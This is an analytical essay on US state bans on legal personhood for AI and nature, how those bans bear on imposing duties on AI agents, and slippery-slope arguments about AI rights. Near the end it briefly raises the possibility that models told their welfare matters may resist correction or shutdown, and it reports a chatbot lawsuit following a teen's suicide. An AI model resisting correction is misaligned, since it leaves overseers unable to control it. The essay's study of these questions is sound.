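Utah's law is more precise than Idaho's. It specifies that the ban binds courts, the Legislature, local councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. It also defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" that state law gives to an individual or to a person other than an individual.

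### Everett and the bills that copied Utah

In November 2024 voters in Everett, a city in Washington State, approved a ballot initiative that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later Hunter Abell, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities. He described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, explains in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that Abell was reacting to a river, but his bill also covered AI because it used Utah's definitions and list of eleven entities. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri used the same list.

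In 2020, after residents of Orange County, Florida, tried to establish rights for two rivers, the state's lawmakers barred local governments from giving legal rights to any part of the natural environment. The law does not mention AI. Liebman does not class it as a nonpersonhood statute, because it only reserves the decision to the state.

Since 2025 most new bills have been about AI itself. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, by Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, describes bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin that would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. A related post, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, reports that many of the bills have almost identical wording, that there is ample evidence of coordination between states, and that almost nobody has organised against the bills.

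### Where the laws and bills stand

Alexander and Caviola reported in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that by September 2026 legislators in twelve states had introduced bills of this kind and four states had enacted them. The four are Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, but only Idaho and Utah have an outright ban.

The first version of North Dakota's bill prohibited personhood, "or any right personhood entails", for environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and governmental entities. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, said that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out legislatures and strip the courts of authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. Legislators then removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's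 statutes. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) still described the law as a ban on legal personhood for AI, and so do Alexander and Caviola. Liebman's account is more accurate because it follows the change in the bill's text.

Tennessee's law also defines "person", excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the word's meaning in the Tennessee Code. It does not mention rivers or animals. The bill as filed would also have excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person", according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Rost lists the bill as pending, but it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate.

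| State | Does the measure also cover nature? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Yes | Ban in force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | The first draft did | Definition of "person" enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Yes | Ban in force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | No | Definition of "person" enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, not law by September |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | No | Introduced in 2025, not law by September 2026 |
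| Missouri | One bill does, another covers only AI | Not law by September 2026 |
| South Carolina | Yes | Not law by September 2026 |
| Washington | Yes | Not law by September 2026 |

Ohio's House Bill 469 will lapse unless it passes by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. The legislatures of Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington normally finish their regular sessions by early summer, so supporters there will probably have to reintroduce their bills in 2027.

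Opponents have challenged only Utah's law in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project and a Utah lawyer, Joel Ban, sued in January 2025, arguing that the Legislature had dictated legal conclusions to judges and so violated the separation of powers in the state's constitution. In a later filing, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) added that the law would "forever bar" courts and future legislatures from recognising nonhuman persons. In its motion to dismiss, the state replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and that the question was political (State of Utah, 2025). On 8 May 2025 the trial judge dismissed the case as non-justiciable, meaning that the court could not properly decide it. Rost, writing about a year later, still calls the case pending, but Liebman cites the judge's order.

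### The case for the laws

Sponsors of the newer bills mostly want to keep people accountable. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies must not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the law professor Michael Froomkin agrees that if an AI had legal personhood, its builders might be able to argue that they were not responsible for what it did. Chesterman's point about self-driving cars supports the sponsors' concern, since a victim gains nothing from a claim against a car that owns no property.

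This is a good argument against letting an AI's liability replace its maker's, but a much weaker one against giving the AI liability or duties in addition to its maker's. Under O'Keefe and his co-authors' proposal, people would still pay when an AI agent broke its duty.

The sponsors in Idaho and Utah were more concerned about farming, mining and water. Their examples were poor, but the worry is realistic. In Ecuador the rights of the Los Cedros forest ended a mining project, and a lake with enforceable rights could restrict how much water Utah's farmers take. This is a reason to refuse rights to lakes and livestock, but protecting farms doesn't require a ban on AI personhood.

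Some supporters also believe that human beings have a special standing that the law should not dilute. One of Brooks's constituents called his bill "a critical guardrail" for human uniqueness. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, appeals to the Christian doctrine that only human beings bear the image of God, and expects AI to be "forever and always" non-sentient. This doctrine gives believers a firm reason to grant every infant rights, regardless of the infant's abilities. But it is about worth, and so about who deserves rights, and gives no reason to exempt machines from the law of fraud.

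### The case against them

Liebman's main criticism is that the statutes are not based on a consistent idea of a person. Brooks said that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies are also legal persons in Utah. When a witness pointed this out in committee, a senator who voted on the bill there mistakenly denied it. Utah's law has no clause protecting companies, as Idaho's does, but they probably keep their personhood because the law's definition mentions "a person other than an individual", which implies that some persons are not individuals.

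Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, answer that the comparison between corporations and AI fails because human beings stand behind every corporation. This distinction is reasonable for now, but it is harder to maintain for a company managed by AI systems. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has used this case to argue that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood. Neither Idaho's nor Utah's ban prevents AI agents from running a company, so an agent might act through a legal person without being one. Ohio's bill would partly close this gap by barring AI from corporate office.

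*Legal Personhood of Potential People* makes another criticism, that the states that deny personhood to AI have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people. It argues that if an embryo's potential is enough, AI's potential to become more like a human being should count too. The analogy is loose, because an embryo may itself grow into a child, whereas a company usually replaces an AI model with a different one. But it is still a fair challenge to any view that bases personhood on potential alone, such as the argument that infants are persons because they will have duties later.

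Rost objects less to the denial of personhood than to the lack of a procedure for revising it. None of the laws and bills he examined has a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, or any provision for scientific review. They also don't distinguish between present AI systems and later ones. The definition of AI quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469* rules out such a distinction, because it applies regardless of labels such as "artificial superintelligence". Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

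He suggests a sunset clause that takes effect after ten years, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Legislators can always repeal a law, but somebody has to propose the repeal and work to pass it, and AI systems have no votes. A sunset clause would force legislators to debate the ban even if nobody had an interest in raising it. The sponsors would give up little, because the ban would stay fully in force until the vote.

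### What the laws do to duties

The critics mostly discuss rights, but the same statutes could block the duties that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose. The statutes' exact wording determines whether they allow, for example, a rule that AI agents must not defraud customers.

It is hard to tell whether the rule would break Idaho's ban, because nobody has defined "personhood". It would under Gray's definition, but not under Kurki's account or the definition that O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer, because in those two a duty alone does not make a person. The ban is in a chapter of the Idaho Code on the parties to civil lawsuits, a small clue that its main aim was to keep rivers and machines from appearing in court in their own names. If so, Idaho could still impose the duty and enforce it against the company that deployed the agent.

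Utah's definition of legal personhood, "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", allows two readings. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) took it to mean having any legal right or any legal duty. On that reading, a Utah court could not hold that an AI agent had a duty not to commit fraud. The definition could also mean having all or most of these rights and obligations, in which case one duty would be far from enough for personhood.

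The narrower reading is more plausible. As Liebman shows, Utah already protects animals from cruelty for their own sake and lets people leave money in trust for a pet. He regards these protections as rights, and the Legislature did not claim to repeal them. Brooks himself told the House that it could still "enhance the rights" of a lake or stream. If a lake can have a right in Utah without being a person, an AI agent can presumably have a duty without being one. Liebman asks whether a city could tax AI without giving it rights, and on this reading the ban on personhood would not prevent such a tax. But the judge who dismissed the challenge did not decide between the readings, and a cautious court might prefer the broader one.

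Ohio's House Bill 469 would leave less room for interpretation. Whatever definitions were chosen, an AI system could not bear responsibility for a harm, and its owners, developers and deployers would be liable. The bill is compatible with part of what O'Keefe and his co-authors want, because people would pay for what agents do. But it would rule out Hernandez Delgado's proposal to make an agent pay from a fund of its own.

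An agent can have a duty of conduct without having to pay for breaching it. Even so, a court might hesitate to find that an agent had committed a legal wrong if it could not legally be responsible for anything. Employers' liability for their employees' wrongs depends on such a finding. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959, which had not become law by September 2026, would have removed any doubt by barring AI systems from holding rights or responsibilities of any kind.

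| State | Relevant wording | Could the state forbid AI agents themselves to commit fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood", undefined | Depends on the definition of a person |
| Utah | No "legal rights and obligations" of a person | Probably, unless one duty counts as personhood |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the Code excludes AI | Yes, but only with a rule that names AI |
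| Ohio (bill) | AI cannot be a person or bear responsibility for harm | Doubtful, and the agent could not be liable |
| Wisconsin (bill) | No rights or responsibilities | No |

Tennessee's definition of "person" is the easiest to work with. It excludes AI agents, so a statute that begins "no person shall" does not apply to them, and judges cannot extend existing fraud law to them by reading the word broadly. Legislators can still write statutes that name AI agents, but they would have to do so for each law they wanted agents to obey. This is a serious inconvenience for a proposal that covers central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law.

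None of these laws can permanently stop a state from reversing its position. Utah's ban applies to the Legislature, but one legislature generally cannot prevent a later one from repealing or amending an ordinary statute, despite the Nonhuman Rights Project's use of the word "forever". A future Utah law could give AI agents certain duties in spite of the ban. The bans matter more for judges and city councils, who cannot repeal them. Alexander and Caviola likewise expect the main effect to be on judges, who can develop the law case by case.

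If legal rights can be separated from duties (severability), legislators who feared only rights for AI could have taken the simpler step of prohibiting AI from holding legal rights, without addressing duties. North Dakota's first draft came closest to this. It banned "any right personhood entails", but it also banned personhood, and the legislature removed both bans.

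## Whether the cases weaken or strengthen the slippery-slope fear

Tammy Nichols called her Idaho bill "proactive" because personhood for rivers and AI was not yet causing any problems in the state. Worries of this kind usually take the form of a slippery-slope argument, which holds that people should refuse a step they might otherwise accept because it will make a worse step more likely. People make at least three such arguments about AI:

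- Duties for AI will lead to rights for AI.
- Personhood for rivers will lead to personhood for AI.
- AI will gain protections while answering for nothing.

The remedies for these fears conflict. Someone who expects duties to lead to rights will want to keep AI agents free of duties, but the danger in the third argument is an agent that has no duties and later gains protections. The arguments also depend on how one step is supposed to lead to the next. The first step might logically entail the second, people might redraw the boundary of a category, or the first law might change the politics of the second.

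### Slopes that depend on logic

On a logical slippery slope, anyone who accepts the first step must accept the next to be consistent. A legislator who bans AI agents from defrauding customers is committed to giving the agents rights only if whoever bears duties must also hold rights.

Infants and the Los Cedros forest have rights without duties. This doesn't refute the converse claim that anything with duties must also have rights, but it undermines the usual reason for believing it, which is that rights are given in return for accepting duties. The Whanganui River doesn't undermine that reason, because its statute gives it both rights and duties.

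The river cases also support AI personhood less than they seem to. New Zealand's Parliament made the river a legal person to settle a Treaty claim, in a form that reflected the tribes' kinship with it. A legislator can accept those reasons without accepting any reason to make a chatbot a legal person. But the statute does remove one objection to AI personhood. The river has neither a mind nor an ability to behave in one way rather than another, so nobody in New Zealand can now say that legal personhood requires either.

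The argument for extending rights to AI is stronger in the case of infants, though it has nothing to do with duties. If a baby has rights because she can be hungry or in pain, anyone who learned that an AI system could suffer would have to explain why its suffering didn't count. Many people would not call this a slippery slope, because the step from infants to AI would be justified.

### Slopes that depend on where people draw a boundary

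Most categories have vague edges, and adding an example near the edge can change what people are willing to include next. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, concluded from three experiments that this shift gives some slippery-slope arguments an objective basis. When the first step and the feared outcome are similar, people are more likely to put them in the same category, and they find the argument stronger.

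Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, described an earlier experiment that shows how this works. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University read an invented story in which the Finnish government protected land from building if it contained an unusually high number of large animal species. Two areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, while two with 224 and 259 had qualified. The students had to think about an undecided area with 179 species.

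The researchers told some students that one further area had 194 species and others that it had 218. Half of the students learned that this area had qualified and then decided whether the undecided area should too. Eleven of 15 said yes when the further area had 194 species, and none of 15 did when it had 218.

The undecided area has 179 species. If the extra area has 194, the two differ by 15 species, while the nearest area that failed differs from the undecided one by 30. If the extra area has 218, those two differ by 39, so the undecided area looks more like the failures.

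The other students rated a slippery-slope argument about the same land. In it, a housing association did not much mind the government protecting the extra area, but feared that the undecided area would be protected next. On average, the students rated how convincing the argument was at 4 when the extra area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found it more convincing in the version where other students did slide.

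In his doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) had 40 students decide twice, first after seeing the area with 218 species and then after seeing the one with 194. A minority accepted the undecided area the first time, but half did the second time, and nobody who accepted it the first time later rejected it.

Corner also tried a case closer to law, set on an invented island where every crime carried a prison sentence of either less than 20 years or at least 20. Fifty-two students rated the argument that putting one kind of assault in the under-20-year group would lead the islanders to put assault with a gun there too. The argument scored 5.0 out of 10 when the first kind was assault with a knife and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon.

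There is little other research to compare these results with. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) identifies only a few lines of experimental work on slippery slopes, including one finding that who makes the argument affects how persuasive it is. The Cardiff participants were students sorting invented cases, and none had a political reason to keep the boundary where it was, whereas legislators and judges often have one.

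#### How close a river is to an AI agent

In the Finnish experiment, the extra area moved the boundary only when it was closer to the undecided area than the nearest failure was. By the same reasoning, rivers would matter for AI only if they brought the category of legal persons closer to AI than it already was, and in most respects they don't. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and a company, unlike a river, can make contracts, manage money and respond to a rule, as an AI agent can.

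Terjesen and Ryall reject the comparison between AI and corporations because human beings stand behind every corporation. Rivers are closer to AI in this respect. People act for the Whanganui, but on most readings of the statute it does not consist of people. Anyone who accepts the river as a legal person will therefore find it harder to insist that every legal person must ultimately consist of people.

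Infants hardly affect this boundary. Babies resemble adults, and nobody who gives a baby rights has moved closer to software.

Giving AI legal duties would probably affect the risk of a slide toward AI rights more than any river case does. An agent that owes duties, and that a court can find in breach of them, resembles a company or an adult more than it would if it were only somebody's property. A judge who had spent a week deciding whether an agent had committed fraud might find it natural to let the agent appeal. The example of infants doesn't remove this risk, because it only refutes the principle that rights and duties always go together, and people who reason by resemblance aren't relying on a principle.

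### Slopes that depend on attitudes and costs

One law can also make another more likely by changing the circumstances in which people vote on it. The American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways this happens in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). Two of the most useful involve costs and attitudes.

#### Lower costs

*Slippery Slope June*, part of a serial version of the article on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, uses gun registration as its example. Someone who doesn't mind the government keeping a list of guns may still oppose the list, because a later government that wanted to confiscate guns could use it to find them more easily.

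Imposing duties on AI could likewise make it easier to grant AI rights. To enforce the duties, a state might need a register to tell one agent from another, a representative to answer for each agent in court, and a fund to pay claims. Hernandez Delgado's proposal has a version of all three. Once these existed, a legislature could pass a fairly short amendment letting agents sue or own property.

The law on infants gave the High Court of Uttarakhand a ready-made way to represent the Ganges, by telling officials to act as parents do for a child. New Zealand's Parliament later reused its formula for the Whanganui River for Mount Taranaki. A legislature that wanted to make an AI system a person could copy these provisions too, but they would make the task little easier, since company law already offers a simple and familiar model. Ecuador's arrangement is even simpler because nobody has to appoint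 a guardian, but it only helps an entity that the constitution already protects.

#### Changed attitudes

Many people assume that an existing law probably has sound reasons behind it, and they may then apply those reasons to new proposals. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, the effect depends on the reasons people think the law had, whatever lawmakers intended.

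A law that forbids AI agents to commit fraud could therefore make people more or less willing to give them rights. People may become less willing if they take the law to mean that AI agents are dangerous and need control, but more willing if they take it to mean that the agents are responsible members of society. Legislators could influence this interpretation by stating their reasons in the statute, although few voters read statutes.

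People who know the history of the Whanganui River statute will see it as a settlement with the tribes, which has no bearing on AI. Others, who know only that a river became a legal person, may conclude that the law can make anything a person when that is useful, and this belief would help the case for AI rights. Ecuador's constitution grants nature rights because nature has value in itself, which gives no support to rights for software. People learn from laws protecting infants that a helpless being's interests matter, but this supports rights for AI only if they come to believe that AI has interests.

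A new law can also change which options seem moderate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* uses handguns as an example. Before any ban, a total ban on handguns looks extreme beside a ban on small, cheap ones. After the narrow ban passes, the total handgun ban becomes the middle option, between keeping the law as it is and banning all firearms. If AI agents had only duties, adding a few rights could likewise look like a compromise between giving them no rights and making them full persons.

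#### A halfway position that few people like

Corner and colleagues applied another of Volokh's mechanisms to identity cards in Britain. Some voters prefer no cards to compulsory ones, but prefer compulsory cards to an expensive scheme that is only half compulsory. If the country adopts the half-compulsory scheme, these voters will push to make cards fully compulsory, although their opinion of compulsory cards has not changed.

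Duties without rights could be a half measure of this kind. Suppose that a senator opposes any legal status for AI, but her state imposes duties on AI agents anyway. Courts then find that the agents own nothing they could use to pay damages and that their trials seem unfair. She may come to prefer letting agents own property to having agents that nobody can collect damages from. Her vote would then add to the pressure that Rozenshtein worries about when he doubts that societies could withhold rights from AI agents forever, even if she didn't believe that the agents deserve anything. A legislature can reduce that pressure by making the people who deploy the agents pay the damages, as O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest.

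### How far the law has moved

Ecuador's courts have extended rights the furthest. The Constitutional Court applied nature's rights to the Los Cedros forest and then, quoting that ruling, to a single monkey. This is good evidence that rights can spread from one holder to a similar one. But here they spread from a forest to an animal that might live in it, towards beings that can suffer rather than towards machines. New Zealand's Parliament has likewise extended its model from a forest to a river and then to a mountain.

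People who want rights for AI have mostly relied on other precedents. Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, looked for the precedents most likely to succeed and thinks its supporters could build on two lines of American cases, about corporations and about intelligent animals. He set rivers aside in a note. In a Yale Law Journal Forum essay that Ehrett criticises, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest suggests that a sentient AI might deserve rights like those of humans or corporations, such as free speech or freedom from unreasonable searches. She bases this on an AI's cognitive abilities and on the possibility that it could be unhappy with how people treat it.

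In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Technologists objected strongly, and Ehrett reports that the idea has not returned in later resolutions. Europe never imposed the liability, so the episode shows how hard that first step can be but not whether rights would have followed.

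In some American states, giving rivers rights has made it harder for AI to gain them. Everett's vote to give the Snohomish River rights prompted a bill that would have denied legal personhood to AI as well. The first step on a feared slippery slope can therefore make the second less likely, when people who see the first take precautions.

### What the public would give AI

In a 2021 survey, before ChatGPT's release, Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults about nine groups and told them to assume that the AI in question could feel pleasure and pain (*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protected each group and how much it should. They also said whether at least some members of the group were "persons" and whether the group should be able to sue in some cases. The table gives the results for four of the groups.

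| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection there should be (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Nonhuman animals | 41 | 73 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

Participants gave the environment far more support than they gave an AI that could feel pain, although the survey's examples of the environment were rivers and trees, which presumably feel nothing. This counts against the idea that people who accept personhood for rivers will go on to accept it for AI. It also fits poorly with the interest theory as an account of public opinion, since the ability to feel did not win much support by itself. Still, participants wanted sentient AI to have about twice as much protection as they thought it had, and a third were already willing to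 call some sentient AI a person.

A newer survey also covered duties. In May 2024, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) questioned 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what an AI system should have if the respondent was confident it had experiences of its own.

Strong majorities of both groups thought such a system should have responsibilities, including being accountable for its actions and treating others well. Fewer people supported protections for it. Among the researchers, for example, 48 percent agreed that people should care for and protect such a system as they do their pets, and 28 percent disagreed. Civil and political rights, such as citizenship and the vote, were among the least popular items. Both groups were much less willing to protect the system's welfare than to protect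 animals or the environment.

Most respondents were comfortable with an AI that has many duties and few rights, even one that can feel. If people found it hard to separate duties from rights, their answers about each should have been closer together. But they were answering questions about imaginary systems before any legislature had imposed duties on real ones, and AI agents have become far more capable since May 2024. Volokh argues that attitudes may change after a law passes, and a survey taken beforehand can't rule that out.

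### Rights that do not wait for duties

Infants have rights because of their interests. The Whanganui River has them because Parliament wanted to settle a dispute, and a business corporation has them largely because they are useful in trade. None of them first had to show that it could keep a duty of conduct. AI systems could gain rights in any of these ways. Researchers might find good evidence that a model can suffer, or a state might let AI agents own property because it wants to attract the companies that run them. Neither route requires the AI to have duties first, so a legislature does not block either one by refusing to impose duties.

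This affects how much blame duties should take. Corner and colleagues measure the strength of a slippery-slope argument partly by how probable the feared outcome is once people take the first step. For someone deciding whether to take the step, it is better to compare that probability with what would happen otherwise. In symbols, the comparison is

P(rights | duties) − P(rights | no duties).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI agents have a 36 percent chance of gaining some legal right by 2050 if they have duties, and a 30 percent chance if they don't. A legislature that refused to impose duties would lower the chance by only six percentage points, and it would lose whatever good the duties might have done. A critic could still truthfully say that there is more than a one-in-three chance of rights following duties, but most of that chance exists without the duties.

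Lawmakers give rights to infants and rivers, which owe no duties of conduct. This makes the second probability, the chance of rights without duties, look higher. The cases therefore strengthen the fear that AI will someday gain rights, but weaken the argument for withholding duties from AI to prevent that.

A critic can reply that duties may still make a large difference. Registers, representatives and trials could speed up the other routes to rights, so that an AI with duties gained property rights in, say, 2035 instead of 2060. The cases can't settle this, because no legislature has yet given duties of conduct to something with no rights and observed the result. The mechanisms of cost and resemblance give the critic some reason to expect an effect. It would probably be smaller if companies, rather than the agents, had to pay when an agent broke its duties.

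### A ban on cruelty to Claude

A company has already protected its AI models without any law giving them rights or duties. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic banned users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Shanklin, Engadget, 2026). The rule took effect on 12 November. It covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Users may still get frustrated with Claude, criticise it or test it, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes.

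Claude has no legal right under this rule. The rule is part of Anthropic's terms of use, so users owe the duty to Anthropic, which can enforce, ignore or delete the rule. Claude is like the elderly mother in Hart's example, who benefits from a promise a man made to her son. The rule does not depend on Claude performing any duty in return.

Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution, not a finding that Claude can suffer. It is weak evidence of what legislatures will do, because a company can change its terms quickly. But it shows that concern about an AI's possible interests can be enough to produce a protection. The ban could also change attitudes in the way Volokh describes, if users infer from it that Claude can be a victim of cruelty. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude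 AI* (2026) reported a backlash and a debate over whether people should treat software like a person.

In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" (quoted in Dreksler et al.). He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, October 2026). If he is right, Claude has no interests for the ban to protect, although the ban might still discourage habits that people would carry into how they treat each other.

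Suleyman's other objection, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), is that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. This slippery slope depends on how the AI itself behaves, so it could be dangerous even if no legislature ever gave an AI a right. The worry is serious, and researchers could test it by training similar models with and without such statements and comparing how readily they accept correction or shutdown. But the objection concerns what developers teach their models. A rule about how users behave could make models harder to control only indirectly, for example if later models learned about the rule from their training data.

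### Protections without anyone to answer for the harm

Some people fear that AI will gain legal protections without being held responsible for the harm it causes. Infants are already in a similar position. In Utah, a three-year-old who blinds her babysitter in one eye is not liable for negligence. Few people find this outrageous, because the child could not have known better and gained nothing from the accident. Those reasons may not apply to an AI agent, which could know the relevant law very well and be earning money for a company.

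The Whanganui statute shows that a legislature can grant rights and impose liabilities in the same sentence. It also partly supports the critics, because Te Pou Tupua cannot sell the riverbed, so a farmer with a valid claim might never be paid. An AI agent with protected property could leave its creditors in the same position, and its owners would have a motive to arrange this.

Ehrett also expects that the developer of an AI with rights would become its representative, because a model can run only on somebody's computers, and that the developer would use the model's supposed interests to gain political influence for itself. His worry is reasonable, but New Zealand did not make the power company the river's guardian. A legislature that gave an AI rights could similarly appoint a guardian with no ties to the developer and forbid the developer to remove that guardian.

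The most practical example of this fear so far comes from a lawsuit that does not involve rights for an AI. In 2024 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, Character.AI. As Ehrett recounts, the company's lawyers replied that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, including speech by nonhuman corporations. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. If a court accepted the defence, the First Amendment could protect what a chatbot says while the chatbot owed no duties and its maker escaped liability. A ban on AI personhood would not prevent this, because the defence relies only on the company being a legal person.
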